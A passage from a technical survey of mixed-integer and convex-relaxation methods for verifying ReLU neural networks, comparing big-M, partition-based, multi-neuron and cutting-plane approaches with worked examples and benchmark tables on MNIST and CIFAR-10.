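The new cuts gave most of the improvement of Gurobi's own cuts in about one seventy-fifth of the time. Gurobi called the separation rule only a few times before it stopped looking for cuts, so further rounds might have lowered the bound more. A bound of 255 is still far from a proof. With the extended formulation, the solver didn't finish even the first linear program on any of the 100 problems. On this network, that formulation needs up to 328,000 copied inputs, even if each neuron copies only the inputs it uses, while big-M has about 4,400 continuous variables.

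### Removing the binary variable

Incomplete verifiers never branch, so they don't need z. Many of them rely on the triangle, and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the resulting limit on their bounds a barrier. The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each activation function as a function of s alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past it by describing the convex hull of a neuron's graph directly in terms of its inputs x and output y.

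To find the tightest upper limit on y at a given input, let ri = (wi·xi − ai)/(Ai − ai). ri is 0 when input i is at the end of its range that minimizes s, and 1 when it is at the end that maximizes s.

1. Start with every input at the end that makes s largest, so that s = u.
2. Move inputs to the opposite end one at a time, in order of increasing ri, for as long as s stays at least 0.
3. Let I be the set of inputs moved, k the next input, whose move would make s negative, and t the value of s just before that move.

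The inequality is then

y ≤ the sum over i in I of (wi·xi − ai) + t·rk.

For the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) at the input (1, 0), r1 is 1 and r2 is 0. s starts at 0.5, and moving x2 from 1 to 0 would lower it to −0.5, so I is empty, k is 2 and t is 0.5. This gives y ≤ 0.5·x2. The neuron's other inequality is y ≤ 0.5·x1. The upper edge of its triangle, y ≤ (x1 + x2)/4, is the average of these two inequalities, so it is redundant.

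Removing the binary variable z doesn't always reduce the number of inequalities. A neuron with ten inputs can have up to 1,260 without z, compared with 1,024 with it. But the most violated inequality can again be found in linear time. General results on linear programming then imply that a program with all these inequalities for every neuron can be solved in polynomial time.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V bounds each neuron with a linear program that starts from the triangles and adds cuts in three rounds. FastC2V carries linear expressions through the network, as CROWN does, without solving a linear program. It first computes a bound with the usual upper edges of the triangles and finds the input that attains it. It then works forward from that input to compute a relaxed output for every neuron. If a neuron's output violates one of the new inequalities,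 FastC2V replaces that neuron's upper edge with the violated inequality. It then recomputes the bound.

In the small network, the upper edges add up to x1 + 2, which gives a bound of 3. If FastC2V picks the input (1, 0), it replaces them with h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and the second calculation gives a bound of 2.

The experiments used seven networks and the first 1,000 test images for each, excluding those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images verified on four of the networks, with the average time per image in brackets. DeepPoly is a propagation method that uses the same lines as CROWN. The last column gives the number of images for which gradient descent found no counterexample, which is an upper bound on the number any verifier could prove. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs.

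| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | LP with triangles | OptC2V | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
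| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the linear programs with triangles on six of the seven networks, and it was faster on all seven. A single well-chosen upper limit per neuron can therefore verify more images than the complete triangle. On the fully connected networks, even OptC2V left several hundred images undecided. Some of them may have counterexamples that gradient descent missed, but the relaxation is probably too loose to verify many of the others.

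### Solving the tighter relaxation on graphics processors

General-purpose LP solvers scale poorly to large networks, and they need more memory and total time as the number of cuts grows. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents custom solvers, designed for graphics processors, for Anderson and colleagues' family of inequalities. These solvers keep z in each inequality but let it take any value between 0 and 1.

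Their solvers work on the dual problem, which assigns a non-negative price to each inequality. Any set of prices gives a valid bound. In the small network, take a price of 0.8 for both h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Since 1 + x2 − h1 and 1 − x2 − h2 are never negative,

h1 + h2 ≤ h1 + h2 + 0.8·(1 + x2 − h1) + 0.8·(1 − x2 − h2) = 1.6 + 0.2·(h1 + h2).

Each neuron outputs at most 2, so the right-hand side is at most 2.4. This proves that the output never exceeds 2.5, although the best dual multipliers, both 1, would give a bound of 2. A dual solver can therefore stop at any time and still return a valid bound. The calculations are similar to running the network forwards and backwards, which graphics processors do quickly.

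The dual problem has one variable per inequality, but most can stay at zero. One of the two solvers, Active Set, starts with only the dual variables for the big-M constraints and improves them iteratively. It periodically applies the separation rule and adds a variable for the most violated inequality. The other, Saddle Point, stores only certain sums of the dual variables, so its memory use doesn't grow as it includes more inequalities.

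On a CIFAR-10 network, Active Set found better bounds on average than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, and took about a twentieth of the time. Part of this advantage came from the hardware, but Active Set was still faster and gave better bounds when both ran on CPUs.

De Palma and colleagues then used these bounds in a branch-and-bound verifier that splits on ReLUs. They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. All the properties were true, and the permitted changes to the images had been tuned to make the proofs difficult. These are the results for the smallest network, which has 3,172 ReLUs:

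| Method | Average time | Average number of subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound, dual solver with big-M only | 827 s | 68,582 | 19% |
| Branch and bound, Active Set | 422 s | 9,472 | 7% |
| Branch and bound, Gurobi LPs with one cut per neuron | 949 s | 1,572 | 15% |
| Gurobi MILP with the new cuts | 3,228 s | 226 | 82% |

The two methods that use Gurobi processed the fewest subproblems but took the longest. On the other two networks, the Gurobi MILP with the new cuts timed out on 64% and 91% of the properties. The cuts had worked well on 692 ReLUs but were not enough to make a general-purpose MILP solver practical on networks five to ten times as large.

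Tightening the bounds also increased the total time beyond some point. When De Palma and colleagues combined Active Set with the faster big-M bounds for easy subproblems, the average time fell from 415 seconds with 100 iterations per bound to 360 seconds with 600, then rose to 463 seconds with 1,650. Partial versions of the formulation, which use only some of its inequalities or weaker forms of them, address the same trade-off between tightness and computing time.

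### An ideal neuron in a network

The formulation is ideal for one neuron whose inputs vary independently within a box. A network combines many neurons, and their inputs usually don't vary independently. Anderson and colleagues point out that combining ideal formulations of single neurons doesn't necessarily give an ideal formulation of the network.

From the second layer on, the box can be much too large. The inputs of h3 are h1 and h2, each between 0 and 2. At h1 = h2 = 1.5, the ideal formulation for this box allows h3 to reach 1.125. Linear programs built from triangles can provide an upper bound of 0.5 on s3, and big-M with that bound allows h3 to reach only 0.5. De Palma and colleagues warn that leaving out separately computed bounds on the pre-activations can make the supposedly tighter relaxation looser than big-M. They therefore keep the big-M constraints with those bounds and add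 the other inequalities.

Neurons in the same layer also share their inputs, and a formulation of one neuron can't take the others into account. Suppose we want to know whether the small network's output can exceed x1 by more than 1.5. The largest possible difference is 1, but at the input (0, 0), the ideal formulations allow h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, a difference of 2. Big-M alone gives the same bound of 2, so the cuts don't improve it here.

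Each of these relaxed outputs is valid on its own. h1 = 1 is the average of the real outputs 2 and 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and h2 = 1 is the average of the real outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But no single set of inputs with average (0, 0) gives both values. Ruling out the combination without branching requires constraints that involve several neurons.

The cuts still shorten the search. Once the solver splits on h1, they lower the bound to 1 in both branches, and the solver finishes the proof after three linear programs. With big-M alone, the bound stays at 2 in both branches, so the solver must also split each branch on h2 and solves seven linear programs in total.

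## Is there a useful compromise between big-M and the tightest formulation?

For a neuron with 784 inputs, the extended formulation adds 784 continuous variables, and the equivalent formulation without those variables has 2^784 inequalities. Big-M needs neither, but its relaxation is weak. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise that divides the inputs into a few groups and treats each group as a single input. It adapts a method that Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2021) developed for general either-or conditions in *Between Steps*.

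### Treating a group of inputs as one

Divide the neuron's n inputs into N groups. Each group g has a partial sum vg, the total of wi·xi over its inputs, so s = v1 + … + vN + b. Let Lg and Ug be bounds on vg. The extended formulation splits every input into an inactive part and an active part. The partition-based formulation splits only the partial sums. An auxiliary variable qg stands for the active part, which leaves vg − qg as the inactive part. The constraints are:

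- (v1 − q1) + … + (vN − qN) + b·(1 − z) ≤ 0
- y = q1 + … + qN + b·z and y ≥ 0
- (1 − z)·Lg ≤ vg − qg ≤ (1 − z)·Ug for every group g
- z·Lg ≤ qg ≤ z·Ug for every group g

Setting z = 1 forces qg = vg in every group, so y = s and s must be at least 0. Setting z = 0 forces every qg to be 0, so y = 0 and s must be at most 0. The encoding is therefore exact for any grouping, and the grouping affects only the relaxation.

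With one group, the formulation is big-M. Substituting q1 = y − b·z turns the first constraint into y ≥ s. The limit q1 ≤ z·U1 becomes y ≤ u·z, where u = U1 + b, and the limit v1 − q1 ≥ (1 − z)·L1 becomes y ≤ s − l·(1 − z), where l = L1 + b. The two remaining limits are redundant.

With one group per input, each partial sum is a single term wi·xi, and this gives the extended formulation. Its relaxation is the convex hull of the neuron over a box of inputs. Each neuron in the small network has only two inputs, so no intermediate number of groups is possible. One group gives a bound of 3 on the output, and two groups give the true maximum of 2.

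The difference in size is considerable for neurons with many inputs. On the classifier with 784 pixels and three layers of eight ReLUs, using two groups per neuron raises the number of continuous variables from 808 to 856, while the extended formulation raises it to 7,208.

### N variables in place of 2^N inequalities

Each qg has two upper limits, Ug·z and vg − Lg·(1 − z). As with the copied inputs in the extended formulation, choosing one limit for each of the N groups gives 2^N linear inequalities that limit y without auxiliary variables. With interval bounds, these are the inequalities in Anderson and colleagues' complete family whose set I contains all or none of each group. Two groups give four inequalities, two of which are already in big-M.

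The two limits also explain why splitting a group tightens the relaxation. Suppose the limits are 3 and 1 for one half of a group, and 1 and 3 for the other. Together, the halves have limits of 4 and 4, so the group can contribute up to 4. After the split, each half can contribute at most 1, the smaller of its limits, for a total of 2. This requires the bounds of the two halves to add up to those of the whole group, as interval bounds do.

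A program could also write down the 2^N inequalities and leave out the auxiliary variables. Tsay and colleagues tried both versions on 100 problems for a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Groups per neuron | Solved with auxiliary variables | Solved with inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 41 |
| 5 | 45 | 7 |
| 10 | 31 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | Too large to generate |

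Big-M solved 38 of the same problems. Two groups were clearly better than that, but ten and twenty were worse, despite their tighter relaxations.

### Which inputs belong together?

Tsay and colleagues illustrate the choice with a neuron that has weights 1, 1, 100 and 100 and four inputs between 0 and 1. If its bias is −101, s ranges from −101 to 101. The table gives the largest output that each relaxation allows at two input points where s = −1.

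| Input | Real output | Big-M | Groups {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} | Groups {x1, x3} and {x2, x4} | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 50 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 50 | 49.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

If x3 and x4 share a group, the relaxation depends only on their sum, so it cannot distinguish the two inputs in the table. Putting them in different groups adds the inequality y ≤ x2 + 100·x4, which eliminates the error at (0, 0, 1, 0). But a much larger term then dominates each partial sum, so x1 and x2 have almost no influence on the constraints.

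Mixing large and small weights works well here because there are as many groups as heavy inputs. A neuron with hundreds of inputs split into two groups usually has many more heavy inputs than groups. For that case, Tsay and colleagues recommend grouping inputs with similar weights and propose two ways to do it. The first sorts the inputs by weight and cuts the list into N parts of equal size. The second, which needs at least three groups, puts the lowest 5% of the weights in one group and the highest 5% in another, then divides the range between them into equal intervals.

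The reasoning is heuristic, but the experiments support it. On the digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, both methods solved more problems than random groups or groups that deliberately mixed large and small weights. Big-M also outperformed the random and mixed groups when linear programs had tightened the bounds.

### Bounds that a box cannot express

Bounds on partial sums can capture some of the dependence between inputs that a box leaves out. For example, if h1 and h2 from the small network form one group, a linear program lowers the upper bound on their sum from 4 to 3.

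Computing such bounds takes two linear programs per group, or four if the neuron's active and inactive phases each have their own bounds. Separate bounds may be tighter because fixing the phase can narrow the range of a partial sum.

With bounds like these, more groups no longer guarantee a tighter relaxation. For h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5), big-M with a linear-programming bound (one group) can be tighter than the ideal formulation over a box (two groups). Kronqvist and colleagues prove that a finer split is at least as tight when the bounds are independent, meaning that the groups' minimums and maximums add up to those of the whole sum.

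Tsay and colleagues found that adding bounds on the whole pre-activation improved all their models. Computing these bounds and those for the N groups takes 2N + 2 linear programs per neuron, or six for two groups, compared with two for big-M.

### How many more problems does it solve?

Tsay and colleagues compared big-M against formulations with two and four equal-size groups on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They gave Gurobi 9.1 one hour per problem on a desktop computer. The first of three tasks was to find the exact maximum of the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, with a limit on the l1 distance. The second was verification with a separate limit for every pixel, where the solver could stop once it had determined the sign of that difference. The third was to find the smallest l1 change that lets a chosen wrong class's score match the right class's score.

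Adding up their results over all networks and limits gives the number of problems solved:

| Task | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 482 | 556 | 557 |
| Verification | 451 | 552 | 470 |
| Smallest change | 75 | 143 | 130 |
| Total | 1,008 | 1,251 | 1,157 |

The two-group formulation therefore solved 24% more problems than big-M, in line with the paper's headline figures of 25% more problems and an average speed-up of 2.2 times. The average times include only problems that all three formulations solved, so they exclude problems on which big-M timed out.

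The advantage varies a good deal between networks. These are some of the individual results, with average times in brackets:

| Task | Network | Limit on the change | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | MNIST, 2 × 50 | 5 | 100 (58 s) | 100 (43 s) | 100 (84 s) |
| Exact maximum | MNIST, 2 × 100 | 5 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| Exact maximum | CIFAR-10, 2 × 100 | 5 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
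| Verification | MNIST, convolutional, 1,852 neurons | 0.05 | 82 (199 s) | 92 (27 s) | 90 (52 s) |
| Verification | CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 neurons | 0.01 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |
| Smallest change | MNIST, 2 × 50 | None | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |

With two groups, the formulation solved at least as many problems as big-M in all 19 sets. With four, it was slower than big-M on the easiest set and solved fewer problems on the largest network. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, however, four groups were the better choice, and performance didn't decline until about seven groups.

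Big-M can also catch up with added cuts, but on some problems the cuts make it worse. Tsay and colleagues added the most violated inequality from Anderson and colleagues' family for each neuron before the search began. On one set for the smaller MNIST convolutional network, big-M then solved 91 problems instead of 68, while no partition-based version solved more than 87. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 5, the same cuts reduced the number big-M solved from 62 to 45. Over the first two tasks together, big-M solved 903 problems with the cuts and 933 without them.

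### The same idea for other either-or conditions

A ReLU is a disjunction with two options, one for each phase. *P-split formulations* (Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay, 2022) covers disjunctions with any number of options and several constraints in each. The constraints may be nonlinear if each is a sum of convex functions of single variables. Putting all the variables in one group again gives big-M, and giving each variable its own group gives the convex hull if all the constraints are linear. With nonlinear constraints, even one group per variable can be looser than the hull.

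The method seems to suit some of these other problems better than it suits neural networks. On one set of clustering problems, big-M failed to finish within 30 minutes and the convex hull formulation took 61 seconds on average. The split versions took between 4 and 13 seconds.

The 2022 experiments also show what happens to a neural network as the number of groups grows. The networks classify digits, and the solver looks for the image with the highest score for a given digit, subject to a limit on the image's total brightness. These are the averages for networks with two layers of 75 neurons and the looser of two brightness limits:

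| Groups per neuron | Time | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (big-M) | 176 s | 1,355,296 |
| 2 | 131 s | 776,591 |
| 4 | 124 s | 459,512 |
| 8 | 172 s | 358,281 |
| 16 | 398 s | 328,487 |
| 32 | 838 s | 327,374 |
| 50 | 1,109 s | 315,059 |

Most of the reduction in branch-and-bound nodes comes from the first few groups. Going from four groups to fifty reduces the number of nodes by less than a third but makes the solver nine times slower, because each linear program is larger. On the easiest set, with two layers of 50 neurons, big-M and two groups both took 21 seconds, and using more than two groups was always slower. The full convex hull formulation was impractical even on this set, since the solver needed more than five minutes to get past the first node.

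### Has the advantage lasted?

Sosnin and Tsay later used the partition-based relaxation to compute neuron bounds. In their problem of finding which states a controlled system can reach, on networks with six layers of ten neurons, it improved on the linear programs built from big-M:

| Relaxation used for the bounds | Time for bounds | Time per solve | Solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 9 s | 423 s | 86 of 100 |
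| Two groups | 38 s | 345 s | 86 of 100 |
| Four groups | 85 s | 272 s | 96 of 100 |

Even for a single solve, using four groups cuts the total time from 433 seconds to 357. In a search for the largest error of a network with only one hidden layer, the choice of relaxation made almost no difference to the solve time.

All these experiments share at least one author with the original method, and no independent group appears to have published a direct comparison. In their 2025 analysis, Plate and colleagues report only that partitions perform better in some applications. In 2026, they still described big-M as the most popular approach. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) acknowledges that partitions often give significant speed-ups, but it uses big-M for clarity and notes that big-M tends to do relatively well on simple problems. Tsay also used big-M in 2026, and reduced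 solve times by up to four orders of magnitude by changing how the network is trained.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage remains with current solvers. The experiments used Gurobi versions 9 and 10, and a solver's general-purpose cuts can make up for part of big-M's weakness, as they did in Anderson and colleagues' tests. Tsay and colleagues left Gurobi's cuts at a moderate setting for most of their experiments. In the verification task, they turned the cuts off for the partition-based models, which did not seem to benefit from them. Turning the cuts off for big-M helped on some problems and hurt on others.

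Better cuts in newer versions could therefore narrow the difference, but nobody seems to have measured this. The software package *OMLT* (2022) lets users switch between the two formulations, so they can test both on their own network.

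## What is gained by tightening several neurons together?

Suppose a network with inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 contains two copies of the same neuron, h = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h′ = ReLU(x1 + x2). It outputs h − h′, which is always 0. But at the input (0, 0), the convex hull of one neuron contains every output from 0 to 1, because 1 is the average of the neuron's real outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A relaxation that treats the copies separately therefore allows h = 1 and h′ = 0, so its upper bound on the difference is 1. Adding the equation h = h′ lowers the bound to 0.

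Branching also closes the gap, but the order of the splits matters. If the solver splits on h first, it needs three linear programs to prove that h − h′ never exceeds 0. When h is inactive, it equals 0, and h′ can't be negative. When h is active, it equals x1 + x2, and h′ can't be smaller than that. If the solver splits on h′ first, the bound stays at 1 in both branches, and the proof takes seven linear programs.

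Exact copies are an extreme case, but all neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so the output of one often limits what another can output.

### How much do one-neuron relaxations lose?

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the best result triangles can give. They bounded every hidden neuron with two linear programs and then solved one more for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

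The table covers MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It gives the percentage of test images on which gradient descent found a failure, and the percentage that each verifier could not prove robust. The fast method propagates bounds without solving linear programs. The MILP verifier is from Tjeng and colleagues and had a time limit of one hour.

| Training | Limit per pixel | Failure found | Not proved, MILP | Not proved, best triangles | Not proved, fast method |
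|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To minimise a relaxation's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the best triangle relaxation failed to prove robustness for 26.4% of the test images, while the MILP verifier failed for only 13.5%. The relaxation was therefore too loose to verify at least 12.9% of all test images, even though they had no counterexample. The gap almost disappears in the last row, where training had made the network easy to verify with this type of relaxation.

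Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation limit each method could prove safe on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the proven limits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change gradient descent found. Some of that gap may come from gradient descent missing smaller harmful changes.

The limit applies to every method that replaces each activation function with a convex region in s and y, computed from separate bounds on each pre-activation. For ReLUs, the triangle is the smallest such region. The limit covers CROWN, DeepPoly and methods that solve the dual of the relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that even the standard Lagrangian dual of the unrelaxed problem gives no better bound.

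Several kinds of method escape it:

- Complete verifiers and methods that combine relaxations with branching, because they split the neurons' ranges.
- Semidefinite relaxations, which use a different type of convex constraint and can represent interactions between neurons in a layer.
- The single-neuron convex hull of Anderson and colleagues, which depends on the neuron's separate inputs and not only on their sum.

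A relaxation that escapes the limit does not always give a better bound. A semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation, for example when a layer has only one neuron. The hull over separate inputs still gives a bound of 1 for the two identical neurons.

### Constraints on small groups

In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues proposed k-ReLU, which relaxes k neurons of a layer jointly. Their worked example has the same first layer as the small network, with s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2. Bounded separately, each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, but the two cannot both be 2. Since s1 + s2 = 2·x1 and s1 − s2 = 2·x2, both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2, so |s1| + |s2| is at most 2.

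For any ReLU, 2·h − s equals |s|. Substituting this for both neurons gives

2·h1 + 2·h2 − s1 − s2 ≤ 2, or h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1.

The triangles alone give only h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + x1. The joint constraint lowers the bound on the output from 3 to its true maximum of 2. It also lets one linear program prove that the output never exceeds x1 by more than 1. The ideal formulations of the separate neurons bound that difference by 2, and improving that bound requires branching.

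The general procedure for a group of k unstable neurons is as follows.

1. Bound every sum of their pre-activations in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 limits on the group's inputs.
2. Divide the resulting region into 2^k parts, one for each combination of phases. The neurons are linear on each part.
3. Compute the convex hull of these parts, including the neurons' outputs.
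4. Add the inequalities that describe the hull to the linear program for the network.

The hull has 2k dimensions, and the cost of computing it exactly grows exponentially with the dimension. The number of possible groups also grows quickly, as in this example of a layer with 100 unstable neurons:

| Neurons per group | Limits on the inputs | Combinations of phases | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
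| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 75,287,520 |

Singh and colleagues compute exact hulls only for pairs and triples of neurons, and approximate the hull of a group of five using the ten triples it contains. They put each neuron in only one group, and group neurons with large triangle relaxations together.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduced the time needed to compute constraints for groups of neurons. Its method adds the output variables one at a time and approximates each convex hull from outside, so the constraints stay valid. For a group of four neurons, computing the exact hull takes several minutes, while the approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. For groups of three neurons on one MNIST network, the approximation was 200 times faster on average and produced a quarter as many constraints. Its regions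 were only a few percent larger than the exact hulls and about a third the size of those allowed by triangle relaxations.

Müller and colleagues found that using this speed to handle many overlapping triples worked better than using it for larger groups. Singh and colleagues' measurements also suggest that most of the benefit comes from small groups. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, they computed the volume of the box that contains all ten outputs. It fell from 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles to 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The volume is the product of ten interval widths, so pairs made the average interval about five times narrower, and triples narrowed it by a further factor of 1.7.

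The next table compares kPoly, the verifier built on k-ReLU, with PRIMA and with OptC2V, which adds cuts for one neuron at a time. It gives the number of images verified out of the first 1,000, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 × 100 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 9 × 200 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
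| MNIST, large convolutional | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |

PRIMA verified the most images on all four networks. The joint constraints don't explain the whole difference, because PRIMA also encodes some neurons with binary variables, and both PRIMA and kPoly use MILPs to tighten some bounds on the fully connected networks. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of joint constraints alone on 100 images, using a small convolutional MNIST network. kPoly verified 20 of them with triangles and 35 with joint constraints. It verified 34 when the groups were chosen at random, so the choice of groups made little difference there.

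### What can joint relaxations make exact?

Larger groups always give a relaxation that is at least as tight, so experiments can't show whether a large enough group would make branching unnecessary. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that it would not, even with an idealised relaxation that computes the convex hull of a whole layer at once. That relaxation requires far too much computation for large networks.

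Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and the first layer

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which ReLUs can express because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The true minimum is 1. If either neuron outputs 0, its term is 1. If both are active, u1 + u2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the terms add up to at least 1.

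The first layer outputs (2, 0) at the input (−1, −1) and (0, 2) at the input (−1, 1). Any convex set that contains both outputs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the later layers output 0. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, however many neurons of a layer it constrains together. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Considering several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues proved that a relaxation restricted to any fixed share of consecutive layers, even 99%, has unbounded error on some networks. The proof inserts layers that copy their inputs until the two critical parts of the network are too far apart for the relaxation to connect them.

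The positive results involve changing the network or dividing the input region. For every ReLU network and input region, there is an equivalent network on which the layer-by-layer hull gives exact bounds. The construction adds a final step that clips the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range. The result still establishes a difference in principle between the layer-by-layer hull and single-neuron relaxations. According to Mao and colleagues, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proved that no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for any ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs.

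One such network computes max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. k-ReLU also gives 1.5 for every k, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one. A relaxation that also involves x2 can include the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to the exact maximum, 1.

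Anderson and colleagues' formulation of a single neuron contains the same constraint. Mao and colleagues use "single-neuron" for relaxations that depend on s alone, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also use the term for their relaxation, which depends on the neuron's separate inputs. The impossibility result for the maximum doesn't apply to the latter relaxation.

Tighter relaxations can also reduce branching. Mao and colleagues proved that branch and bound needs no more final subproblems in the worst case with whole-layer hulls than with a single-neuron relaxation, provided that it stops only when the relaxation guarantees exact bounds. For one family of networks, it needs exponentially fewer. The comparison leaves out the much greater computation needed to bound each subproblem with whole-layer hulls.

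### Cuts that involve many binaries

k-ReLU and PRIMA link neurons within a layer. A MILP solver can generate cuts that link pre-activations, outputs and binary variables from any layers. It derives them from the constraints alone, without using the fact that they describe a neural network.

As an example, take four neurons with inputs between −1 and 1:

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1.5), ReLU(−x1 + x2 − 1.5), ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1.5).

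Each of the four neurons is active only near one corner of the square and outputs at most 0.5. No two are active at once, so their outputs never sum to more than 0.5. But at the input (0, 0), the relaxation allows each neuron to output 0.25 with z = 0.5, for a total of 1. The ideal formulation of each neuron allows the same total.

The big-M constraints imply z ≤ 1 + s/3.5 for each neuron. Adding this inequality for the first two gives

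z1 + z2 ≤ 2 + (2·x1 − 3)/3.5,

which is at most about 1.71. But z1 + z2 must be a whole number, so it is at most 1. The same rounding works for every other pair. Adding the three inequalities for a group of three neurons and dividing by 2 limits the sum of their binaries to 1.5, which again rounds down to 1. One more round gives

z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 ≤ 1.

Each output is at most 0.5·z, so this cut lowers the bound on the total to 0.5, the true maximum. The inequalities for pairs are not enough, because they still allow all four binaries to be 0.5.

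Solvers use several families of cuts based on rounding, including Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that Gurobi could settle some problems with little or no branching, even though faster specialised verifiers ran out of time on them. They attributed this to the cuts Gurobi adds before it branches.

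Their method, GCP-CROWN, brings such cuts into a verifier that runs on a graphics processor. It builds on β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that extends CROWN to account for the phases already fixed. Like De Palma and colleagues' solvers, GCP-CROWN works on the dual problem. It gives each cut a multiplier and improves the multipliers by gradient ascent, so it never has to solve a linear program exactly.

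The cuts come from CPLEX, because Gurobi cannot export its own. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching switched off, in a separate process for each wrong class. Meanwhile, the verifier starts branching on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive. CPLEX generates all the cuts from the original problem, before any split, so they are valid in every branch. The verifier handles the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until better cuts are available.

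Zhang and colleagues tested this on oval20, a benchmark of three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour. These are the results for the smallest network:

| Method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set, from De Palma and colleagues | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| Gurobi with bounds from α-CROWN | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
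| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The averages count each timeout as a full hour, and timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. On the problems it finished, β-CROWN took about 10 seconds on average. The cuts therefore help mainly by settling the few very hard problems. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 problems.

On oval21, a harder set of 30 properties, β-CROWN's verifier proved 11 and Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds proved 15. GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 (the paper gives both figures). Gradient descent had found counterexamples to three of the others. MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with joint constraints of the type used in PRIMA, proved 10.

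The benefit was less consistent on larger networks. The next table gives the percentage of 200 CIFAR-10 images that each method verified on two convolutional networks. The last column gives the percentage that the network classified correctly and for which gradient descent found no counterexample.

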